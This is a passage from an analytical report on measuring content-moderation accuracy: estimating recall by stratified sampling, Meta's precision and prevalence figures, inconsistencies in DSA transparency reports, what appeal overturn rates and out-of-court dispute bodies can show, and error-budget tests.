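To estimate recall, a platform also needs to know how many violations it missed, and those are somewhere among the posts it left up. Labellers check a random sample of visible posts to find p, the share that break the rules. Then

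missed violations = p × number of visible posts

recall = correct removals / (correct removals + missed violations)

The stronger classifier in the first section correctly removed 45,000 posts a day and missed 5,000 violations among 9,855,500 visible posts. Only about one visible post in 2,000 was a violation, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five, and could easily contain two or nine by chance. The number of labels needed to estimate p within a relative error e, with 95% confidence, is

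n = (1.96 / e)² × (1 − p) / p

Wei and colleagues calculated the results for several values of p:

| Share of visible posts that violate | Labels to get within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

For the example platform, getting within 20% would take about 189,000 labels. That is more than 300 hours of work at 600 labels an hour, the speed Wei and colleagues report for their own annotation.

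But a platform that catches most violations doesn't need such a precise estimate of its misses. With about 30,000 labels, its estimate of the 5,000 misses could be off by half in either direction, but recall would still lie between 86% and 95%.

Labelling mistakes are a bigger problem than sample size here. If labellers mistake one innocent post in 2,000 for a violation, the estimated number of misses nearly doubles, and recall appears to be 82% when it is actually 90%. Collecting more labels of the same quality would only make the platform more confident in the wrong figure.

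### Sampling more heavily where violations are likely

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling to reduce the work. A classifier first scores every visible post, and the platform sorts the posts into bins by score. Labellers check a random sample from each bin. The platform then averages the bins' violation rates, weighting each by the number of posts in it:

p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

Here N_h is the number of posts in bin h, N is the total number of posts, and p_h is the share of sampled posts in that bin that labellers judged to be violations. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but can't bias the result, because people decide what counts as a violation and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

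Labels are best divided among bins in proportion to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the number of posts in bin h and p_h is the share of them that are violations. Larger bins get more labels, as do bins where violations are neither very rare nor nearly universal. Suppose the 100,000 top-scoring visible posts on the example platform contain 4,000 of the 5,000 missed violations. Labellers should then draw about 17% of their sample from that 1% of posts. This reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the misses within 20% from 189,000 to about 54,000.

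A platform doesn't know the rates p_h in advance, so it starts with a small pilot sample from every bin. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary violation and one imaginary innocent post to each bin's pilot results. Without these additions, a bin whose pilot contained no violations would get no further labels, even if the bin contained thousands of misses.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, an archive of 1.7 million comments from news sites, each rated for toxicity by at least 10 people. About 100,000 of the comments were toxic. The researchers built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of 10 keywords. It removed 57,000 comments with a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic. The researchers then hid the toxicity labels and counted how many they had to reveal to estimate that share.

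| Method | Labels to get within 20% | Labels to get within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2,247 | 35,942 |
| Eight bins, scored by a simple word-based model | 1,242 | 19,936 |
| Eight bins, scored by RoBERTa, a 2019 language model | 940 | 15,025 |

An estimate within 20% puts the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%, which is enough to show that it misses most toxic comments. Bins with equal numbers of comments worked better than bins covering equal ranges of scores. Too many bins wasted labels, because each bin needed its own pilot. With perfect knowledge of the labels, the best bins and allocation would have needed only 353 labels, so better ways of choosing them could reduce the labeling further.

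### Personal attacks in six Reddit communities

Wei and colleagues then estimated what share of personal attacks Reddit's moderators removed in December 2022. For each of six communities, they sorted up to 100,000 comments into eight bins and labelled 50 from each bin. Records of removed comments were incomplete, so they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack, which makes the recall figures upper estimates.

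| Community | Visible comments that were attacks | Comments removed | Upper estimate of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% |

The result is convincing for r/politics, where recall is about 10% even under the generous assumption, but much weaker for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one r/legaladvice removal in 10 was for a personal attack, recall there was about 34%.

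The published confidence intervals also seem too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the estimate of 1.50% comes from only six attacks among 400 comments, but the published interval is 1.25% to 1.75%. Wei and colleagues' own calculation implies that an interval that narrow would take about 5,000 labels. With 400, it should run from roughly 0.6% to 2.4%, so the upper estimate of recall could be anywhere from 76% to 93%. Wei and colleagues say their results conclusively show that r/politics has the worst problem with personal attacks among the six subreddits, but with wider intervals it may not differ from r/AskReddit.

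The study is still good evidence that measuring recall is practical for platforms. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though Wei and colleagues had trained the scoring model on a different community. Five thousand labels would take one person little more than a day.

### How Meta measures its errors

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the first of three measures the company publishes of its moderation, an estimate of the share of enforcement actions on content that were correct. The company samples content it has acted on, has people label it, and reports a 95% interval. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta warns that labellers sometimes make mistakes and that the measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions under its Community Standards. The company samples content in multiple languages but doesn't name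 them.

The second measure, false positive volume, estimates how many pieces of content Meta removed by mistake. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision separately for each type of harm, applies it to the number of removals of that type, and adds up the results. Separate estimates matter because precision can vary by type of harm. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of content as spam with a precision of 95%, and 8 million as violent threats with a precision of 70%. It has mistakenly removed 15 million pieces of content as spam and 2.4 million as threats. Applying its overall precision of about 94% to the threat removals would give an estimate of only about 450,000 mistakes.

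When Meta has too few samples for one category, it uses the precision of the next broader group. This is sensible when calculating a total, but it could badly understate mistakes in a small category that is hard to judge. All the caveats about precision also apply to this measure.

Prevalence, the third measure, covers what Meta failed to remove. Wei and colleagues quote Facebook's 2019 explanation that it samples content people have seen and labels it to find how much "shouldn't be there". The latest figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook. If that range is a 95% confidence interval, simple random sampling would need more than a million labels to produce it, so Meta presumably samples more heavily where violations are likely.

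Outsiders can't calculate recall from these three measures, because precision and removals are based on pieces of content, while prevalence is based on views. They would need Meta to disclose how many separate violating posts those views represent.

A change in labelling alone can also change measured prevalence. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent and graphic content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work. If so, users may have been seeing just as many violations before, and the earlier figures were too low.

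This uncertainty remains even after an outside review. The audit firm EY examined Meta's enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly according to its stated criteria. But EY also warned, in its opinion published in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that different acceptable measurement techniques could give "materially different measurements".

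### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

Meta's first published precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports the company's counts of mistaken removals, which give a very different impression from the percentage Meta emphasised.

| What Meta compared the mistakes with | Result | Question it answers |
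|---|---|---|
| All content that users produced | Less than 0.1% | How likely is Meta to remove a post by mistake? |
| All content that Meta removed | About one in 10 | If Meta removes a post, how likely is the removal to be wrong? |
| Nothing (a plain count) | More than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram | How many mistakes did Meta make? |

All three figures describe the same mistakes, about 573,000 a day. The first sounds reassuring mainly because users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content. If that means at least 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.03% of them, so "less than 0.1%" was a cautious claim.

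The first figure is close to the false positive rate, because nearly all content is innocent. It is useful to someone deciding whether to post, but it is a poor measure of the quality of Meta's decisions. If users posted enough extra holiday photos to double the total amount of content, and Meta removed none of them, the figure would halve even though the removals were no more accurate. The second figure is the relevant one for someone whose post has just been removed. The third is best for estimating total harm, although it gives a deleted comment the same weight as a deleted news report.

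None of the three figures shows how many violations Meta missed. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes much less content will make fewer mistaken removals. Each figure therefore needs to be reported with a measure of misses.

### What the Digital Services Act asks platforms to report

The DSA requires online services, except micro and small businesses, to report on their moderation at least once a year. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so twice a year and break down the accuracy of their automated tools by official EU language.

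Because the law doesn't define accuracy, Wei and colleagues argued that it should mean precision and recall. Their reasoning was partly legal. Wrongly removing content interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, while missing hate speech fails to protect somebody from discrimination, so the two figures show how a platform balances those rights. Ordinary accuracy hides that balance, as the keyword filter showed. They also warned that a platform could choose whichever test set made it look best, such as all visible content or only content that users had reported.

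*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) solved part of this problem by introducing a common template, which the largest platforms had to use for data from July 2025 onwards. The template requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures and publish a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views.

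But the template gives no formulas and doesn't specify a test set. Platforms are supposed to report all three figures "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense if taken literally, because a test set of removed posts contains no misses. Recall would always be 100%, and accuracy would always equal precision. A platform has to add some posts that its system left up, and recall and accuracy depend heavily on which ones it adds.

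Platforms published the first reports in this format in early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, but it doesn't say the same about the accuracy of those decisions. Davy called the accuracy information that platforms had published under the DSA "essentially meaningless".

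### Why the 2025 figures can't rank platforms

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms reported the first three columns of figures below themselves. The last column is derived from those three, assuming that each platform calculated them all on one test set.

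| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
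| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The calculation uses the fact that every error is either a miss or a false positive. With a share π of violations in the test set, recall R and precision P,

1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

Facebook's figures can be consistent with each other. If fewer than 1% of test items are violations, a system can miss nearly half of the violations and still classify more than 99.5% of all items correctly, which rounds to an accuracy of 1.00.

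YouTube's recall of 0.0015 means that its system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content. A system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. If 96% of TikTok's test items were violations, a system that removed everything would have had higher accuracy than TikTok reported for its own system.

Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures can't all come from one test set, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 0.89 or higher. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over several classifiers or taken them from different tests. Other platforms may have done the same, which would make their implied shares wrong too. Either way, the published figures don't come from comparable tests.

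Trujillo and colleagues say that the data can't establish the causes of the inconsistencies they found. Several ordinary choices could produce figures like these:

- A platform may test a narrow classifier against every kind of violation. If a classifier catches 90% of one type, but that type makes up only one violation in 600, its recall for all violations is 0.0015.
- A platform may count violations that human reviewers removed as misses by the automated system. Facebook's recall of 0.52 could then mean that automation handled about half of the known violations and people handled much of the rest.
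- A platform may include only violations that somebody has already noticed. A system that catches 1,000 of 10,000 violations would appear to have a recall of 91% if users reported only 100 of the other 9,000.

The last possibility is the most worrying, because it makes a system look better when users report fewer violations. A platform that carefully searched a random sample of visible posts would find more of its own misses and report a lower recall than a competitor that didn't. Facebook's figure might therefore be lower than X's because Facebook searched more carefully for misses, although the reports don't prove this.

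Platforms also have different rules. A site that bans only obvious spam can reach higher precision and recall than one that tries to judge harassment, even with a worse classifier. Some platforms also broke down their figures by country, although the template asked for a breakdown by language, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown.

Even the number of removals is uncertain. Under the DSA, platforms must also send an explanation of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared this database with the platforms' own reports. YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content under its own rules, but the database contained only about 170,000. LinkedIn's figures were 4 million and 150,000, while Facebook's were closer, at 172 million and 184 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation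 but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Outsiders can't draw a proper sample of automated decisions without a consistent record of which ones were automated.

Meta has also published two different sets of precision figures for the same period. Its DSA reports gave 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, while its global figures for the third quarter were just above 90% and 87%. The DSA figures cover automated tools, while the global ones also include human decisions. Someone who saw only the DSA reports might think Meta was wrong about one removal in 25 or 30 rather than one in 10.

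To rank platforms fairly, a regulator would need to randomly sample removed and visible posts from each one and have the same labellers judge them under a common definition of a violation. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the labelling would be affordable for common violations, though agreeing on the definition would probably be harder.

### Errors that random samples don't reveal

If the labellers who check a sample misapply a rule in the same way as the system, they will approve those mistakes. Suppose 20% of a platform's removals come from a shared mistake, such as treating quotations of abuse as abuse, and 5% of the rest are wrong for reasons that labellers recognise. Measured precision will be 96%, but true precision will be 76%.

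Having several people check each item reduces independent mistakes but doesn't correct shared ones. If each labeller independently gets 10% of items wrong, using two labellers and a tiebreaker reduces the error to 2.8%. If all three follow the same mistaken instruction, they will repeat the same error. To find such errors, the platform needs somebody who didn't learn the rule from the same training material, such as the people who wrote the rule or outside experts on the language and subject. Their disagreements with the regular labellers can reveal shared mistakes that more routine labels would miss.

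Using AI to label samples could make measurement and enforcement more likely to share mistakes. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence while also deploying more advanced AI for enforcement. This could make much larger samples affordable, but if similar models do both jobs, they may overlook the same coded insults or misunderstand the same jokes. Wei and colleagues consider human labels essential for an unbiased estimate. A reasonable compromise would be to have AI label most of the sample, have people independently relabel a random part of it, and use the differences to correct the overall estimate.

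A platform also can't use a sample to measure its error rate on anything the sample leaves out. If labellers can't read a language, the platform can't learn its error rate in that language from posts in other languages. It also can't learn its error rate for one kind of action from a sample of another. Meta defines precision over pieces of content, so the figure doesn't cover the wrongly deleted accounts that Constantin reported.

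Adding account bans to the same precision measure would do little to reveal wrongful bans. Suppose a platform makes 400 million removals with a precision of 90% and also bans a million accounts, half of them wrongly. Its combined precision would be 89.9%, and hardly anyone would notice the 500,000 wrongful bans. A separate random sample of 1,000 bans would let the platform estimate the share of wrongful ones to within about three percentage points.

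## Using appeals to test and correct the error rate

Appeals from users who think a platform treated them wrongly can reveal mistakes outside the random sample of decisions that the platform pays people to review. They can correct individual mistakes and can sometimes prove that a platform made more mistakes than it said it would accept, but they are a poor way to estimate the error rate itself.

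### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that end in a reversal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures in two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%. The error rate across all moderation decisions may differ from 30%, because users don't choose at random which decisions to appeal.

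Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly, and 20% of the people who wrongly lost a post appeal. The overturn rate then depends on how many actual violators also appeal and how lenient the reviewers are.

| Violators who appeal | Deserved appeals granted | Undeserved appeals granted | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 70% | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 16% |

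In every row, 10% of removals are wrong. If the platform in the top row halved its mistakes and nothing else changed, its overturn rate would fall only from 39% to 27%. Platforms also choose which decisions users may appeal. If a platform accepts no appeals against spam removals, wrongful spam removals never affect its overturn rate.

Differences between real platforms are just as hard to interpret. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates what large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, and YouTube reversed 9.6% of 7 million. These rates differ almost fivefold, but the platforms look closer in accuracy if we divide reversals by the number of actions each took on its own initiative, using counts that Trujillo and colleagues collected. TikTok's reversals equal about 2.8% of its actions, while YouTube's equal about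 2.2% of its actions on user content, or 0.9% if its actions on advertisements are included.

YouTube received far more complaints per action than TikTok did, and it issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". YouTube may get more hopeless appeals, or it may be too quick to call an appeal hopeless, and we can't tell which from the overturn rate.

Online marketplaces had the highest reversal rates. Shein, a clothing retailer, reversed its decision in 93.5% of complaints, and Google Shopping did so in 90.3%. A seller may be able to settle a dispute by sending a document the marketplace had never seen, so the original decision could have been reasonable on the evidence available even though the seller had broken no rule.

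The information users can send with an appeal therefore matters too. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or provide evidence. Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the company has four months from 30 November 2026 to make the changes. Meta's overturn rate may well rise afterwards, even if its classifiers make no more mistakes than before.

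### What Appeals Centre Europe can and can't show

The DSA also lets users in the EU take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six social media platforms. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Its staff check whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, but the platform doesn't have to accept the result.

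Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* says the centre received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 and could accept about 12,400 of them. It made more than 10,200 decisions but saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases. In the other 7,378, the platform sent nothing and the centre ruled for the user by default.

| Dispute about | Decisions after review | Disagreed with the platform | Default decisions |
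|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% | roughly 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Default decisions don't show whether the platform was right. Counting them as platform losses, as headlines often do, would raise the centre's overall figure from 59% to 88%. Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that the centre had overturned more than three-quarters of decisions, but that figure included cases where the platform had sent no content. By Maynard's count, 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and many of those were probably defaults too.

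Missing content also makes the 52% figure for removals uncertain. Platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% of the removal disputes the centre decided, if they were right in every case it couldn't review, to 84%, if they were wrong in all of those cases. This range applies only to disputes that people chose to bring, not to removals in general.

The 63% figure for content left up depends heavily on who brought the disputes. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor it supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Hate speech made up about two-thirds of the reviewed cases about content left up. In the remaining third, the centre disagreed with platforms about 48% of the time. So we can't conclude from the 63% and 52% figures that platforms miss violations more often than they wrongly remove posts.

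The centre can identify particular mistakes and show where a platform should look for more. It agreed with digiQ, a Slovak organisation, in 84% of the disputes it reviewed, most of them about hate speech in Slovak. digiQ picked those posts, so platforms may be missing much less than 84% of Slovak hate speech. Still, these decisions would give a platform good reason to label a random sample of Slovak posts.

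### Reversals set a minimum number of mistakes

Appeals can establish a minimum number of errors even though they are a selective sample. If a platform has reversed 47,000 removals because they were wrong, it made at least 47,000 wrong removals, no matter who appealed. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, develop this idea into a test of moderation quality in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they did not test the method on real moderation data.

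For this test, an institution must state its error budget in advance: the largest share of its actions that it will accept being wrong. In their example, a platform with an error budget of 3% makes one million removals and later reverses 47,000 of them. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, so the platform exceeded its budget. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require sampling the removals or estimating how many wronged users didn't appeal, because more appeals from those users could only have raised the minimum.

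This conclusion depends on several conditions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the million removals, and the platform counts no removal twice.
- The reviewer had the same evidence as the original decision-maker, and applied the same version of the rule just as strictly.
- The reviewer was right to reverse the decision.
- The platform set the budget before it knew the results, and meant it to apply to this set of removals rather than to a long-run average.

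Reviewers will sometimes restore a post that did break the rules, so Agarwal and colleagues allow for mistaken reversals. Let D be the number of removals, R the number of reversals, b the error budget and ε the share of reversals that should not count. The platform has exceeded its budget if

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

With the figures above, this holds for any ε below 36.2%. To dispute the conclusion, the platform would have to say that more than a third of its reversals were mistaken or didn't belong in the count. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge whether such a large share is plausible.

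The test can also show that a platform has exceeded its error budget before all appeals are decided. If no reversals are mistaken, a platform heading for 47,000 reversals exceeds its budget after the first 30,000, or about 64% of them, and one heading for 150,000 exceeds it after 20%. Later appeals can only add reversals, so they can strengthen the finding but not weaken it.

Condition two excludes reversals based on new evidence. Such a reversal still corrects a false positive for the user, but it doesn't show that the system misjudged the evidence it had. Once Meta's users can attach files, the company will need to record which reversals depended on them. Otherwise it won't be able to tell whether its classifiers or missing evidence caused the mistakes.

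Poor record-keeping can easily produce a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely explanation for a positive result is that the reversals and removals come from different populations. For example, a platform may switch off a faulty classifier, restore thousands of posts at once, and record them alongside successful appeals.

TikTok's published figures show why it is hard to check a reported error rate against appeals. Its reversals in the second half of 2025 equal about 2.8% of its actions, but the precision it reported for automated moderation implies that only 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. Both figures could be right, because some of the reversals may concern human decisions, posts that TikTok left up, or removals from before July. Excluding 13% of the reversals would account for the difference.

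Even with perfect records, comparing reversals with measured precision would mostly test whether the measurement is accurate. Suppose a platform's share of wrong removals rises from 2% to 8%, and its labelled samples correctly record the change. Valid reversals can't exceed 8% of removals, so they won't contradict the measured figure, even though the share of wrong removals has quadrupled. Comparing reversals with a fixed limit of 3% of removals could reveal the increase.

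A platform can't use the test to prove that it is within its error budget. If only 10,000 of the million removals are reversed, the true number of wrong removals could be 10,000 or 200,000. Reviewers who apply a rule wrongly in the same way as the classifier will reject valid appeals and keep the number of reversals low. When reversals don't exceed the budget, the platform has to check a sample of decisions to find out whether its errors do.

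### A matching ceiling on recall

User reports set a similar limit on recall. When somebody reports a post that the system left up and the platform then removes it, the platform has confirmed a miss. If T is the number of correct removals and C the number of confirmed misses, then

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

In the illustration, the platform reversed 47,000 of its million removals, so at most 953,000 were correct. If it also confirmed that it had missed 140,000 violations, its recall was at most 953,000 / 1,093,000, or 87.2%. It can't have met a 95% recall target, even if it missed no other violations. As a rule of thumb, a platform has failed a 95% target if its confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of its removals.

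The platform must count correct removals by every system that enforces the rule. If it overlooked two million correct removals by another classifier, the true ceiling would be 95.5%, and it might have met the target after all. The recall ceiling is easier to get wrong than the test for wrong removals because a large platform may have many separate systems removing the same kind of content. The platform should also subtract confirmed misses that were really mistaken removals, just as it subtracts mistaken reversals.

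### A test with no target to apply it to

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA doesn't require platforms to set a target. Platforms have to disclose indicators of accuracy after the fact, but if they haven't announced an error budget, nobody can hold them to one. The law also doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions that no appeal has overturned. The appeal record couldn't then be used to check that figure, because the figure is calculated from it.

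Publishing a budget would make the test possible but also give the platform a reason to manipulate it. The platform in the illustration could grant 28,000 appeals instead of 47,000. Its confirmed errors would fall to 2.8% of removals, just within the budget, but 19,000 people would lose appeals they would otherwise have won. The platform could also restrict the right to appeal. If users could contest only 25,000 of the million removals, reversals could not exceed 2.5% of removals.

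The test even disadvantages platforms that restore posts whenever they have doubts. This policy helps innocent users but produces more reversals. Agarwal and colleagues exclude these platforms because the appeal reviewers there apply a looser standard than the original decision-makers.

A generous budget would also make the test easy to pass. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to publish the same target they use internally and to explain any change. They also want someone outside the company to set the counting rules before the results come in, and platforms to publish the share of removals that users can appeal. None of these measures would catch reviewers who reject deserved appeals, but a regulator could have independent labellers check a random sample of rejected appeals. This would need far fewer labels than searching all visible posts for misses.

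### How many mistakes appeals correct

Appeals are also a remedy for wrongly punished users. If 20% of these users appeal and 70% of those who appeal win, appeals correct 14% of the mistakes. The example platform that wrongly removes 99,500 posts a day would restore about 13,900 of them and leave about 85,600 down. The stricter threshold in the first section would have prevented about 94,500 of the wrong removals, but it would also have missed more violations.

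Better reviewing has limited value when so few people appeal. If reviewers granted every deserved appeal, they would still correct only 20% of the mistakes. If 40% of wronged users appealed and reviewers were no better than before, appeals would correct 28%.

An appeals process is therefore a weak reason to lower the threshold for removing posts. Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong removal that nobody corrects, and a successful appeal undoes half of the harm. Correcting 14% of wrong removals then reduces their average harm by 7%. The platform should remove posts with more than an 8.5% chance of breaking the rules, instead of the 9.1% it would use without appeals.

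A platform can use appeals to find similar errors that nobody has appealed. If a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts that quote the same news headline, users might win back 140 of them on appeal. Once the platform recognises the pattern, it can find the other 860 and restore them without waiting for appeals. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

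Very few people pursue a case outside the platform. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Appeals Centre Europe received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in its first seven months of covering the site. Pinterest reported about 184 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, so the low number of disputes almost certainly doesn't mean that its users had nothing to contest. The centre has suggested that Pinterest tell users more clearly about their right to an outside appeal.

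Many people who find an outside body discover that it can't help them. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work, rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which rules out two common complaints about wrongful bans. It accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but people have to fill in its forms in one of seven.

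### Who pays for an outside appeal

Fees affect who appeals and whether platforms have a reason to make fewer mistakes. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and adding an outside appeal made the players acting as platforms decide more accurately.

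However, the experiment used rules that the present system lacks. The outside decision was binding. The person complaining paid a significant fee. If the complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body; otherwise it paid nothing. Under the DSA, decisions aren't binding, all eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose. Users can choose between bodies, so one that charges is likely to lose cases to those that don't. Hungary's body used to charge about €10 but dropped the fee in March 2026.

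Suppose a platform faces 1,000 disputes at €100 each, and better moderation cuts the share it loses from 60% to 30%. It would save €30,000 under the experiment's rules, but under the current rules it would save nothing unless fewer people filed disputes. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the current system makes platforms more accurate.

Sullivan and colleagues' point about incentives is sound, although they write from an industry partnership that has organised platforms to work on outside appeals, and platforms would benefit from fewer free disputes. A fee would discourage hopeless cases, but it would also discourage people who can't spare the money or doubt that the platform will obey the decision. Making only the platform's payment depend on the outcome would restore part of the incentive without charging users. It would also give dispute bodies a financial reason to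 rule against platforms, so regulators would have to check the bodies' decisions.

### Slow decisions that platforms can ignore

A successful appeal may come too late to undo much of the harm. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision. A photographer may still be glad to get an old picture back after two months, but a post about next week's election will be useless by then. A shop that loses its account for 65 days will not recover the lost sales, even if the platform restores everything.

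Winning an appeal may not change anything either. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights had recommended close to 90% of the time, but Meta did so only about 13% of the time. People who complained about TikTok got the result they wanted in 69% of cases, compared with less than 7% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three hate-speech organisations, and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

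People who have lost a whole account are in the worst position. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. Most of these users will therefore get a default decision in their favour that Meta is free to ignore. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Meta's new commitments do not solve the problem of unjustified suspensions.

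The European Commission has started to examine these weaknesses. Its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, covers eligibility, the exchange of case information, fees, how platforms tell users about outside appeals, and whether platforms carry out the decisions.

Before ruling on a dispute, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can end the dispute quickly by reversing its decision. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases, though at one platform the share was only about 2%. Some platforms may reverse decisions to avoid the work of a dispute. But if they can recognise a mistake as soon as they read the user's explanation, they should ask for that explanation in their own appeals process.

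### Appeals decided by software

Automation could make appeals much faster, but software can correct mistakes only if it detects or uses information the original system didn't. The DSA also prohibits platforms from deciding internal complaints solely by automated means.

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a language-model system for appeals in online commerce. In its test set of 27 real cases, the 19 that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.89 investigative steps, compared with 2.00 for the other eight. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that quick reviews tend to leave mistakes in place. An automated system that can check documents and account history could be much more useful than one that only rescores a post.

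Platforms could let software recommend a quick reversal in clear cases and require a person to investigate before rejecting an appeal. Innocent users would get their posts back sooner, and nobody would lose an appeal because software had repeated its own mistake. Some violating posts would also return, and their number could grow quickly if violators learned what kind of explanation worked, so the platform would need people to check a random sample of the reversals. The platform could also use this sample to estimate ε for the test against its error budget.

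## Checking which groups bear the errors

An average error rate can look acceptable while a small group of users suffers a large share of the mistakes. To detect this, an institution has to measure errors separately for different languages, dialects and groups of people. It then has to decide which differences to correct, because it usually can't equalise every error rate at once.

### One threshold, unequal errors

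Take the platform with 10 million posts a day, a prevalence of 0.5%, a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 2.5. Innocent posts score 0 on average, and about 0.6% of them exceed the threshold. Suppose one group's innocent posts score half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because the group uses words that the classifier associates with abuse. The threshold is then only two standard deviations above the group's average, so its false positive rate is 2.3%. If the group writes a tenth of all posts, it receives 29% of the wrongful removals, although the overall false positive rate is only 0.8%.

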